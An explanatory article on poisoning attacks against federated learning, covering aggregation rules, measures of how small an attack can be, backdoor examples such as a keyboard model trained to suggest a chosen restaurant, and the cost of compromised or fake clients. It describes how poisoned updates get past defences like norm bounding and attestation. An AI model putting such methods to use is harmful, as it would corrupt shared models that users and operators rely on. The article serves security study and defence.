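# Minimality in data and model poisoning: why attackers limit how much data or how many local models they contribute

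## How does federated learning work, and what can an attacker change?

A poisoning attack corrupts a machine-learning model during training by tampering with what the model learns from. The attacker may want the model to fail in general or only on certain inputs. Researchers study how many of a model's contributors an attacker must control and how much of each contribution the attacker must alter. These questions arise especially in federated learning, where the contributors may be millions of strangers' phones.

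Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with its owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term at Google for a "loose federation" of devices, which they called clients, coordinated by a central server. One of their motivating cases was a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. It learns best from what people really type, which includes passwords and private messages that nobody should have to upload. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, list three systems in use: Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri, and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

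### One training round

Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give 500 to 10,000 rounds as typical for phones, spread over one to ten days. A round goes like this:

1. The server selects *n* of the *N* clients. A phone may qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current shared model.
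3. Each client trains that model further on its own data.
4. Each client sends back a local update, which is the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received.
5. The server combines the local updates by some formula, the aggregation rule, and adds the result to the shared model.

A model here is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a local update is a list of the same length that gives the change in each parameter.

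The standard aggregation rule is Federated Averaging, a mean that gives more weight to clients with more data. Write $w_t$ for the shared model at the start of round $t$, $u_k$ for the local update from client $k$, and $d_k$ for the number of training examples that client holds. Then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{d_k}{d_1 + \dots + d_n}\, u_k$$

where $\eta$, the server's learning rate, sets how much of the averaged update the server applies. With $\eta = 1$ the new shared model is simply the weighted average of the clients' models.

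Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 1.00, and five clients hold 100 examples each. Their local updates are +0.05, +0.10, +0.14, +0.21 and +0.15. The mean is +0.13, so the parameter moves to 1.13. If the fifth client held 600 examples, its weight in the mean would rise from one fifth to three fifths and the parameter would move to 1.14. The extra weight hardly matters if the fifth client is honest, but it could matter a good deal if the client is dishonest, because Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the server cannot see how much data a client really has.

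With equal weights again, a hostile fifth client might want to set the parameter to 0.00. The four honest updates add up to +0.50, so if the fifth client sends −5.50, the mean is −1.00 and the parameter moves from 1.00 to 0.00. More generally, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one client that can send any update can force any result under any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights.

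Their proof assumes the attacker knows everyone else's updates, which a real attacker usually does not. But Sun, Kairouz and colleagues observe in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) that honest updates are small once training has nearly converged, so an attacker who ignores them misses the target only slightly. In the example, an attacker who ignored them would have sent −5.00 and put the parameter at 0.10. The attacker's bigger problem is that −5.50 is 26 times the size of the largest honest update, a difference the server can act on.

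### Phones and institutions

How often a hostile client can send an update depends on the kind of system. In a cross-device system, the clients are phones or other consumer devices, numbering from a few thousand to billions, and the server picks a small fraction of them for each round, usually 50 to 5,000 according to Avent and colleagues. Phones drop out constantly, the server does not address them individually, and most will help train a given model at most once. Sun and colleagues suggest ten million phones, with 100 to 1,000 selected per round, as a realistic scale. Even with 1,000 selected per round, an attacker with one phone would be selected about once every 10,000 rounds on average, and training may well end before then.

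In a cross-silo system, the clients are between two and about a hundred institutions, such as hospitals or banks, and normally all of them take part in every round. A single hostile client, which would have a negligible effect among phones, "could have enormous impact" here, Avent and colleagues write. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that one client could have this much influence but doubt that one would be hostile, because contracts bind these institutions and professionals maintain their software. Researchers have studied cross-silo systems less than cross-device ones, according to an interview study of practitioners, *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025).

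### Where the poison enters

In data poisoning, the attacker changes some of the examples on a client before local training, for instance by giving them wrong labels. The client's unmodified software then trains on them and sends the resulting update. The attacker needs only some influence over the data the device collects and does not have to break into the device. The attacker also never sees the shared model, so in the practical case that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, the attacker prepares the bad data once, before training starts, and cannot adjust it afterwards.

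In model poisoning, the attacker alters a client's model update after local training and before it reaches the server. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced this as a new class of attack. The attacker has taken over the client's learning software, perhaps with malware, and so controls the local data, the training procedure and its settings, and the update sent to the server. The attacker can also read the shared model whenever the server selects a compromised client, and can change tactics from one round to the next. All this requires getting past the security of the device's operating system, which is much harder than feeding the device bad examples.

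Every data poisoning attack ends up as an altered update, so model poisoning can do anything data poisoning can. It can also produce updates that no training data could. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model in which one part outputs the larger of two numbers. The gradient of that function (how fast the output changes as one input changes) is always 0 or 1, so no training example will make unmodified software compute a 7, but a model poisoner can report a 7 directly. It is less clear how much this extra freedom helps an attacker. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal result.

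An attacker could also target the server. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) classifies attacks on the aggregation step separately. Someone who controls the server can alter the shared model directly, so they have no need to keep the number of compromised clients small.

### Why the server cannot check the data

In ordinary training, the company that builds a model can search its dataset for mislabelled or odd examples and delete them. It cannot do this in federated learning, which exists to keep clients' data off the server. Existing frameworks also do not verify that a client has trained correctly, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted in 2018.

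The updates that the server receives can reveal information about users' data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model based on word counts, where the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words the user typed. Engineers therefore developed secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. This protects users' messages from the server's operator, but it also hides hostile updates.

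*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the main platforms and found that more than half of the industrial ones do not use secure aggregation. On those platforms the server can inspect each update, but spotting a hostile one still requires a standard for what is normal. Honest clients hold different data, such as handwriting, vocabulary or patient records, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their models differ considerably as a result. A hostile update of −5.50 would still stand out among values near 0.1, but one of −0.1 might not.

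### What the attacker wants

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's accuracy on inputs in general. Many papers call such attacks "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a machine that may send any message. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to cause wrong answers on a particular set or class of inputs, such as ten specific photographs, without affecting the model's answers on other inputs.

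A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be artificial, such as a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image, or it can be a feature already present in an unaltered image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a model that classifies every car with a racing stripe as a bird. Sun and colleagues give the example of a keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant's name after the phrase "my favorite restaurant is". They use "targeted" and "backdoor" to mean the same thing, while Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish between the two terms.

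Researchers disagree about whether untargeted attacks or backdoors are easier to hide. Sun and colleagues regard untargeted attacks as easier to detect, because the model visibly gets worse, whereas the defender seldom knows in advance which backdoor to look for. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply, in effect, that the operator of a model that reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack. Both seem right for attacks of different sizes, since an operator would notice a collapse in accuracy but may miss a loss of a few points.

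Two measures recur in the experiments. The attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the model labels 900 of 1,000 pictures of striped cars as birds, as the attacker intended, the rate is 90%. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. Someone planting a backdoor wants a high attack success rate and unchanged main-task accuracy, because a drop in accuracy would raise suspicion. For an untargeted attack, the drop in main-task accuracy is the measure of success.

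An attack's success rate also depends on when it is measured. Later rounds of honest training tend to weaken a backdoor, so the rate can be high in one round and low some rounds afterwards. Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the backdoor worked well for at least one round, reasoning that a security hole is dangerous even if somebody patches it later. Chen and colleagues think that peak or final-round figures make attacks look more effective than they are, and want researchers to report how steady the effect is and how much it reduces main-task accuracy. A 90% success rate in one paper may therefore not be comparable to 90% in another.

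### How the server combines the updates

The aggregation rule determines how far a hostile update can move the model. The same five clients illustrate how the rules differ. Four send honest updates of +0.05, +0.10, +0.14 and +0.21, and one sends a hostile update of −5.50.

**Plain averaging** takes the weighted or unweighted mean, which is −1.00 here. It is still the usual choice. Of the 14 industrial and academic platforms that Chen and colleagues list, 11 offer no rule designed to resist poisoning.

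**Norm bounding** limits the size of each update before the server averages them. The size is the norm $\lVert u \rVert$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If it exceeds a limit $M$, the server multiplies the update by $M / \lVert u \rVert$, which shortens it without changing its direction. The hostile client can still lower the mean, but the limit restricts how much. With a limit of 0.25, its update of −5.50 becomes −0.25 and the mean is +0.05.

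**The median** takes the middle value for each parameter separately, here +0.10. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define **the trimmed mean**, which also treats each parameter separately. The server removes a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest. With a fraction of one fifth, it removes −5.50 and +0.21, and the other three values average just under +0.10.

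**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues devised, scores each update as a whole. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates are hostile. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest others, then keeps only the update with the lowest total. With $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, it compares each update with its two nearest neighbours and picks +0.10. Krum ignores more distant updates because otherwise one hostile client could shift the centre of the group with an extreme update, and an accomplice could submit an update at that centre and have it selected. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages the several updates with the lowest totals.

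These three rules and norm bounding can each withstand only a limited number of hostile clients, and some of them lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with the images spread unevenly over 1,000 clients. Plain averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum, which discards all but one update, reached 46.9%.

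The median, the trimmed mean and Krum also require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Norm bounding requires only the size of each update. In principle, a client could prove cryptographically that its update is within the limit without revealing the update, but doing this efficiently was still a research problem when Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019.

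## What does it mean for a poisoning attack to be minimal?

A poisoning attack is minimal if the attacker could not get the same result with less. "Less" can mean changing less inside each compromised client, for instance by mislabelling fewer photographs or sending a smaller local update, or it can mean compromising fewer clients. An attack can be minimal in one sense but not the other. In the five-client example, the attacker compromised only one client, but that client's update was 26 times the size of the largest honest one.

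Statisticians studied a similar minimum long before federated learning. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of a sample that someone would have to replace to push the estimate as far off as they liked. Davies and Gather trace the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s, in *The Breakdown Point*.

In an early explicit statement of the idea in machine learning, Mei and Zhu (2015) wrote in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* that an attacker who wants to cover their tracks will make "the fewest manipulations to the training set as possible". Later papers on federated learning use "minimal" in their titles for quite different quantities. *Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification* (2025) limits how far the attacker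 distorts images, while *Federated Learning Minimal Model Replacement Attack Using Optimal Transport* (2024) limits how many of a model's neurons (its small computing units) the attacker replaces.

### Change within a client

The simplest measure is the poisoned data rate (PDR). If client $k$ holds $d_k$ examples and the attacker has poisoned $p_k$ of them, then

$$\text{PDR}_k = \frac{p_k}{d_k}$$

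Papers use different denominators for the poisoning rate. If an attacker adds 25 poisoned examples to a client's 100 clean ones, the rate is 20% when measured against the enlarged dataset but 25% against the original one. Wan and colleagues describe the rate as a fraction of the training data, but the denominator in their formula is the client's benign dataset, which would give 25%. The gap between the two rates is small here and grows as the attacker adds more poisoned examples.

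The ambiguity does not arise if the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes alteration as less realistic than addition, because the attacker would have to break into the defender's database. That objection is weaker in federated learning, where the data is stored on clients, some of which the attacker may already control.

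The poisoned data rate also doesn't measure how much each example changes. Mei and Zhu illustrate why this matters with the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 points slopes down by about 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. Their hypothetical attacker wants to flatten the line by altering the recorded days as little as possible.

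Which attack is minimal depends on how the changes are measured. If the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, the best attack moves almost every point slightly. If the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack leaves 100 points alone and moves the last one a long way. With a slope of exactly −0.1, the spread-out attack takes five days off the figure for 1900, adds five to the figure for 2000 and changes the years between by less, for a total of 255 days. The concentrated attack adds about 172 days to the figure for 2000 and changes nothing else. Its total is smaller, but its sum of squares is about 29,500, compared with about 860 for the spread-out attack.

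In model poisoning, the attacker edits the update itself, so the measures have to compare two lists of numbers. Let $v_k$ be the update that client $k$ would have sent honestly and $u_k$ the update it actually sends. Three quantities are then easy to confuse:

- the number of parameters altered, which is the number of non-zero entries in $u_k - v_k$
- the extent of the alteration, $\lVert u_k - v_k \rVert$
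- the size of the update that the server receives, $\lVert u_k \rVert$

In a model with 10,000 parameters, changing one entry of the update by 1 alters the update to the same extent, measured by Euclidean norm, as changing all 10,000 entries by 0.01, since $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 1$. But the second change affects 10,000 times as many parameters. Guo, Wang and colleagues observe in *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) that existing attacks manipulate all parameters uniformly, although some matter far more than others. Their attack confines the poison to a small part of the network.

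The size of the received update can be misleading too. In a sign-flipping attack, the client sends $-v_k$ instead of its honest update $v_k$. This changes every non-zero entry, and the total change is twice as large as the honest update. But $-v_k$ has the same norm as $v_k$, so norm bounding treats the two alike.

### Counting clients

The other sense of minimality concerns the number of compromised clients. If the attacker controls $C$ of the $N$ clients in the system, the compromised client rate (CCR) is

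$$\text{CCR} = \frac{C}{N}$$

The denominator is all clients, not just the $n$ that the server selects for a round. If the server selects at random, the compromised share of the selected clients equals the overall share on average, but it may be higher or lower in any one round.

To see how the two rates combine, suppose 1,000 clients hold 100 examples each, and the attacker poisons 1,000 of the 100,000 examples. The attacker could poison every example on ten clients or one example on every client.

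| | Ten clients, fully poisoned | 1,000 clients, one poisoned example each |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of all data | 1% | 1% |
| Poisoned data rate in each affected client | 100% | 1% |
| Compromised clients | 10 | 1,000 |
| Compromised client rate | 1% | 100% |

When clients hold equal amounts of data, the poisoned share of all data is the compromised client rate times the average poisoned data rate of the compromised clients. This share is 1% in both columns, so "1% poisoned data" alone could describe either arrangement, or anything between them.

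Whether the arrangement matters depends on how the system trains. Suppose all 1,000 clients take part in a round, each runs a single training step on all its data, and the server takes the plain average of the results. If both arrangements contain the same 1,000 poisoned and 99,000 clean examples, they produce the same shared model, because averaging the clients' averages gives the average over all 100,000 examples.

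Real systems depart from this in several ways. A server using a trimmed mean might discard all ten malicious values for a parameter, but it cannot trim away 1,000 clients whose values have each shifted slightly. A server that picks 100 clients at random per round receives exactly 100 poisoned examples every time under the spread-out arrangement. Under the concentrated one, it also receives 100 on average, but about 35% of rounds will include none of the ten compromised clients.

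### Counts and shares

The number of clients an attacker controls reflects their workload more closely than the share does, but the share better reflects their weight in the average. One per cent of 1,000 clients is ten clients, which one person might manage. One per cent of the ten million phones that Sun and colleagues suggest as a realistic scale is 100,000.

The breakdown point helps to show when the minimum is a number of clients and when it is a share of them. If the server takes a plain average and does not limit the size of updates, one hostile client can move the result any distance, whether there are five clients or five million. If the server takes the median, the attacker needs a majority of the updates to do this, such as three of five or 501 of 1,001, though moving the median only a little may take far fewer. Enrolling more honest clients therefore makes an attack harder if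 it needs a fixed share, but not if it needs a fixed number.

In machine teaching, a field that studies how to choose training data for a learner, a model's teaching dimension is the size of the smallest training set that conveys it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, with negative examples below it and positive ones above. The learner needs around 1,000 random examples to place the cut-off to within 0.001, but a teacher who already knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above, however precise the learner has to be.

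A poisoner resembles such a teacher, but usually supplies only part of the training set instead of all of it. *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations* (2023), which studies attacks on models meant to treat demographic groups fairly, analyses the effect of this difference for one family of attacks. The clean examples also influence training, so the attacker needs enough poisoned ones to outweigh them. The paper derives a minimum for the ratio $P/N$, where $P$ is the number of poisoned examples and $N$ here is the total number of training examples. The minimum is lower if the learner processes more examples in each training step. It rests on assumptions about the attack and about how thoroughly the model has already learned from clean data, so it can't be assumed to hold for poisoning in general.

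### Two ways to pose the attacker's problem

Write $c(a)$ for the cost of an attack $a$, in clients, examples or whatever else the attacker wants to save, and $s(a)$ for its success. An attacker who needs a certain level of success $\sigma$ solves

$$\min_a\; c(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(a) \ge \sigma$$

An attacker with a fixed budget $B$ solves

$$\max_a\; s(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(a) \le B$$

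Zhu and colleagues describe two forms of the machine teaching problem and treat data poisoning as a special case. Only the form that minimizes the poisoning needed to reach a set goal requires a minimal attack in the strict sense. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) is a recent example. The attacker chooses the damage in advance, such as a 10% reduction in accuracy, and steers the shared model to that level. The attack reached its target with fewer malicious clients. Experiments that compromise, say, a fifth of the clients and report the attack success rate use the other form, which fixes the attacker's budget.

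The two forms often have the same answer. For example, a circle encloses the greatest area for a fence of given length and is also the shortest fence around a given area. Aravkin, Burke and Friedlander (2012), in *Variational properties of value functions*, proved that this holds under a general condition. For attacks, the condition is that every most-effective attack within budget $B$ spends the whole budget. Then $B$ is also the least cost of achieving that much success, and exactly the same attacks solve both problems. The theorem does not require the cost and success functions to be convex (bowl-shaped), which is useful because neural networks rarely give convex problems.

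Attacks on federated learning can easily break the condition. Suppose the best attacks with one, two, three and four compromised clients have success rates of 30%, 70%, 95% and 95%. With a budget of two clients, an attacker can reach at most 70%, and reaching 70% takes two clients, so the two forms agree. With a budget of four, the attacker can reach 95% with three or four clients and has no reason to prefer three, but the least-cost form requires three. Estrin and Friedlander (2020), in *A perturbation view of level-set methods for convex optimization*, give a simple mathematical example of the same failure: if the task is to make $|x|$ as small as possible while keeping it at or below 1, the answer is 0, with or without the limit of 1.

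A further mismatch arises because an attacker can only compromise a whole number of clients. In this example, an attacker who needs 80% must compromise three clients and may reach 95%. That attacker would be satisfied with any three-client attack above 80%, while an attacker with a budget of three clients would want the most effective one.

If an attack succeeds with 20% of clients, the minimum is at most 20% under those conditions. To find the minimum, a researcher has to lower the percentage until the attack fails. Even then, someone may devise an attack that needs fewer clients.

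Mei and Zhu used a compromise between the two forms, minimising the sum of the attacker's effort and distance from the goal. Their experiments show that a successful attack can take much more effort than necessary. In one, the attacker altered data on 1,600 wines so that only alcohol content would seem to predict quality. A simple attack achieved this with an effort of 515, measured by the squared changes to the data, while the optimised attack needed 370. In another, the attacker taught a spam filter to ignore the word "credit", and optimisation reduced the effort from 390 to 232.

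It is hard to prove that no attack could succeed with fewer poisoned examples, though it is easier for a particular poisoned model than for a general aim. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) distinguishes between attackers who want some effect, such as lower accuracy, and attackers who want the victim to end up with one specific model. For a specific model, researchers can sometimes calculate a number of poisoned examples below which no attack can succeed. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) uses such lower bounds but notes that an attacker who only wants wrong answers for some group of inputs could aim for a different model that has the same effect and requires fewer poisoned examples.

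### Budget, visibility and impact

Minimality and stealth are different properties of an attack. Mei and Zhu come close to equating them, since their effort function represents an attacker who prefers small manipulations to evade detection. Kumar, Mohan and Cenkeramaddi (2024) treat them separately in their survey, *The Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning*. They assess attacks by budget, visibility and generalizability (broadly, how well an attack carries over to other settings), and look for attacks that combine a low budget and low visibility with high impact.

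The work on medical images defines the terms similarly. Budget is the number of manipulations the attacker can make, visibility is whether they set off a detector, and impact is their effect on the model. Minimality concerns budget, but it is meaningful only for a stated impact, because otherwise the minimum is zero manipulations.

An attack that changes few points can still be easy to notice. In the lake data, the attack that altered a single year would be minimal by the number of points changed, but an extra 172 frozen days would stand out on any plot, and Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts check extreme points first. Changing nearly every year by five days or less would be much harder to notice.

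Visibility also depends on the defender. If a server adopts secure aggregation, a hostile update becomes less visible even though neither the update nor the attacker's budget has changed.

### Borderline cases

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) studied a single malicious client that enlarges its update to overcome the other clients' updates. This attack uses the minimum number of clients, but its update is far from minimal in size. Under plain averaging with equal weights, one update of size 10 adds as much to the sum as ten updates of size 1 in the same direction, so an attacker can send a larger update instead of using more clients. Norm bounding limits the size of each update, so an attacker who has reached that limit needs more clients to gain more influence in a round.

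*SoK* (2025), a review and benchmark of attacks and defences, describes a method called "A Little Is Enough", in which a few clients make small, carefully chosen changes to their updates. These changes may affect every parameter in the model, so within a client the attack is minimal in the size of its changes but can be maximal in the number of parameters it alters. The poisoned data rate doesn't measure either quantity, and it can be zero because a model poisoner need not touch any training data.

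**Honest clients hold poisoned data.** An attacker can leave doctored material on the public internet for others to collect. Suppose 1,000 phones save the same doctored photograph and later train on it. Their updates carry the poison even though their owners are honest and their software works correctly. *Threats to Federated Learning*, a 2020 survey, makes this point about data poisoning in general. Judged by their updates, all 1,000 clients count as compromised, at least for the one example the attacker controls. But the attacker made only one photograph and broke into none of the phones. A compromised client rate of 100% would describe how far the poison had spread but would be a very poor guide to how much work the attack took.

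## What limits an attacker's budget in federated learning?

Each client an attacker compromises takes money or effort, or adds to the risk of getting caught. Research on poisoning long gave this little attention. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, earlier papers on untargeted attacks assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker could control at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. If that is right, attackers compromise few clients because they can't realistically compromise more, whatever they would prefer.

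### Getting hold of phones

A model poisoner needs a botnet, a network of devices under one person's remote control. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe several ways to get one. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and root them (take administrator control of the operating system). They could pay for access to someone else's large, undetected botnet. Or they could build a new one by compromising a popular app, or a software kit that many apps include, and exploiting unpatched security holes.

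Most rented devices may be useless to an attacker, which would reduce the large apparent savings of renting over buying. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) considers a botnet of traffic cameras and wi-fi routers at $1 per device. The botnet's owner generally doesn't know which applications the devices run, so the attacker can't pay for only those that run the target application. If 1% of them do, the attacker must pay for 100 devices to get one useful client, at a cost of $100. This cost depends heavily on the percentage, and would be $2 for an application installed on half of all devices. Neither paper cites a source for its price.

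The $25 phone may also be too basic to take part. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, which then ran only on phones with a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory.

### Staying undetected and up to date

Once the botnet exists, it has to evade anti-malware software and services such as SafetyNet, which Android used at the time to detect tampered devices. Google's federated system makes a similar check called remote attestation. Bonawitz and colleagues wanted people to take part anonymously, so the server could not require them to log in. It relies on Android to confirm that the device and the app are genuine. This check should catch rooted phones and modified apps.

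They say that attestation gives only "some protection", and they do not address content farms, where somebody uses ordinary phones to feed a model chosen material. Attestation can't detect a content farm because its phones and app are genuine. It therefore hinders model poisoning far more than data poisoning.

A model poisoner also has to keep the malicious code working as the real app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues think this may take a skilled engineering team, which would have to reverse-engineer machine-learning tasks that change frequently. Google's own account partly supports them. Its engineers could start or end several experiments a day. About once every three months, a software change broke compatibility with older phones in a way they could fix by converting the task, and slightly less often a change needed a complicated workaround. However, Google prepared special versions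 of each task for phones running software many months old, so an attacker whose code was a few months out of date might still receive tasks that it could run.

Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a team with this much access to phones could also make money by stealing passwords, committing advertising or bank fraud, or demanding ransoms. This is a good reason to expect few ordinary criminals to poison models. The argument is weaker for an attacker who wants the model itself to fail, such as the paper's example of a company that would gain if a competitor's service became a few points less accurate.

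Attackers also have limited time to compute on each phone. In Google's system, a phone abandons training if it is no longer idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Rounds for the keyboard's next-word model took two to three minutes. The server typically invited 130% of the devices it needed, so it could ignore those that dropped out or reported late. Chen and colleagues note that several attacks require extra computation before a client can send its update, which makes a late report more likely. This limit matters less to an attacker who has bought the phones and can keep them charging all day, and it hardly matters to one who simulates phones on a powerful computer.

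### Why deeper access means fewer clients

Data poisoning avoids most of these obstacles because the attacker doesn't modify the phone's software. The genuine app still passes attestation and updates as usual, so the same effort should reach more clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* also suggests that many more clients may be vulnerable to data poisoning than to model poisoning, especially among phones.

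Shejwalkar and colleagues set the attacker's share of clients at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Model poisoning takes more work, which explains why its share is lower but not why it is ten times lower. Someone who bought phones for a content farm would pay the same $25 for each phone with either attack, and data poisoning would save only the work of rooting the phones and maintaining the code.

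Data poisoners face a second limit, on the amount of poisoned data per client. Training on more mislabelled examples makes a client's update larger, so it can do more damage under plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues cap the poisoned data at about 100 times what an average client holds. In their experiments, the cap is about 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, where an average client has around 50, and about 2,000 for FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where an average client has around 20.

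On a phone, processing time limits how much poisoned data an attacker can use. If a phone needs two seconds to train on an average client's data, it would need 200 seconds to train on 100 times as much, which is longer than a three-minute round. The limit of 100 times is rough, since a faster phone or a smaller model would allow more, and it doesn't apply to model poisoning, which needs no poisoned data. Institutions such as banks and hospitals can limit an attacker by inspecting the data that their customers or patients supply and removing a contribution far larger than the rest.

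### The bill for a billion clients

At $25 a device, controlling 0.01% of the clients in a system of one billion, as the newer assumptions allow, would take 100,000 devices and cost $2.5 million. Controlling a quarter of them, as the older assumptions allow, would take 250 million devices and cost $6.25 billion. A wealthy company or a government could afford $2.5 million, but it is hard to imagine anyone spending $6.25 billion to degrade a keyboard's performance.

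The same percentages give very different bills in smaller systems:

| Clients in the system | Devices for 0.01% | Cost at $25 each | Devices for 25% | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 250 million | $6.25 billion |
| 10 million | 1,000 | $25,000 | 2.5 million | $62.5 million |
| 10,000 | 1 | $25 | 2,500 | $62,500 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues propose a ceiling of 0.01% of clients for every cross-device system, from about a thousand clients to ten billion. That is a tenth of a phone in the smallest system, one phone in a system of 10,000 clients, and a million phones in the largest. An attacker who could afford a million phones could buy about a thousand times as many as the smallest system has clients. Their cost argument limits the number of devices an attacker can control, which is a tiny percentage of clients only when the system is huge.

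The table includes only the price of the phones. Rooting, electricity, connections and staff would cost extra. The table also counts the attacker's phones as part of the original total. If the attacker instead adds phones to a billion genuine ones, the total grows, so reaching 25% takes about 333 million phones and $8.3 billion. At 0.01%, the difference is negligible.

### Fake clients

The strongest challenge to these figures is that an attacker can create fake clients instead of compromising genuine ones. Cao and Gong (2022) propose this in *MPAF*, while accepting that an attacker could not afford to compromise a large share of the genuine clients in a system of millions. An ordinary computer can run many free emulators that imitate Android phones, and the attacker fully controls each one without having to break into anything. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) make the same case in *Model Poisoning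 Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, and in one experiment they assume one fake client for every five genuine ones.

Mozaffari and colleagues put prices on the difference. With their $1 devices, 100 compromised clients cost $10,000 because the attacker discards 99 devices out of every 100. A fake client does not need a device with the application already on it, so 100 fake clients cost $100. The attacker does need slightly more of them, since each one enlarges the system. To make up a share $r$ of a system with $N$ genuine clients, the attacker must add

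$$F = \frac{rN}{1-r}$$

fake clients. For 10% of a system with 1,000 genuine clients, that is 112 after rounding up, compared with 100 if the attacker takes over existing clients.

Fake clients hold no real data, so the attacker knows less about what an honest update looks like. To make up for this, Mozaffari and colleagues tested an attack that combines fake clients with a few compromised genuine ones. The attacker trains an image generator on the genuine clients' data and gives the generated images to the fake clients. Three compromised clients and 97 fake ones cost $300.

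In one test on CIFAR-10, a fifth of the clients were hostile and the server took the median of the clients' updates. A mixture of compromised and fake clients cost $500 and cut the model's accuracy to 11.5%. Using only compromised clients cost $20,000 and cut it to 10.6%, about what guessing among ten categories would achieve. Using only fake clients cost $251 and left it at 32.8%. If these prices are roughly right, the cost of compromising genuine clients is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a system that lets fake ones in.

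The main disagreement is therefore about whether systems let fake participants in. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already prevent Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many participants. They argue that if someone could run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning. The advice is sensible, but some providers may not have followed it.

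Mozaffari and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, take a middle position. They accept that nobody could inject fake clients into Gboard or Siri on a large scale, but think that applications built on third-party software may be vulnerable. This view seems the most reasonable. The very low percentages apply to large apps with working attestation, and an operator who lets anyone register should not rely on them.

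In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), a single malicious client creates many false identities because controlling many real clients would take too many resources in a large system. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that a Sybil attack can be as simple as registering several clients, although some systems limit how many new clients may join in each round.

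### Insiders and institutions

The price per device is also the wrong measure for an attacker who works on the app. A developer who slips malicious code into an update, or into a software kit that the app includes, could reach every phone that installs it at no extra cost per phone. This attacker is limited by the need to get the code past colleagues and by the consequences of being caught. Google's system, for example, accepts a training task only if engineers have built it from code that their peers have reviewed.

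Shejwalkar and colleagues agree that an insider is one of the more plausible ways to control 10% or more of clients. They set this case aside because an insider could probably control the server too, and would then not need hostile clients. This reasoning may not apply to the developer of a third-party software kit, who could reach the phones without access to the server.

Percentages of compromised clients are less meaningful in cross-silo systems, because with at most about a hundred institutions, one client is already 1% or more. The main barriers to an attacker are contracts and professionally maintained software. An outsider who broke in would risk prosecution and would have to maintain access, because model poisoning works over many rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues contrast this with well-known data breaches, in which thieves copied information and left without changing the victim's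 infrastructure. They conclude that model poisoning is not a practical threat in cross-silo systems.

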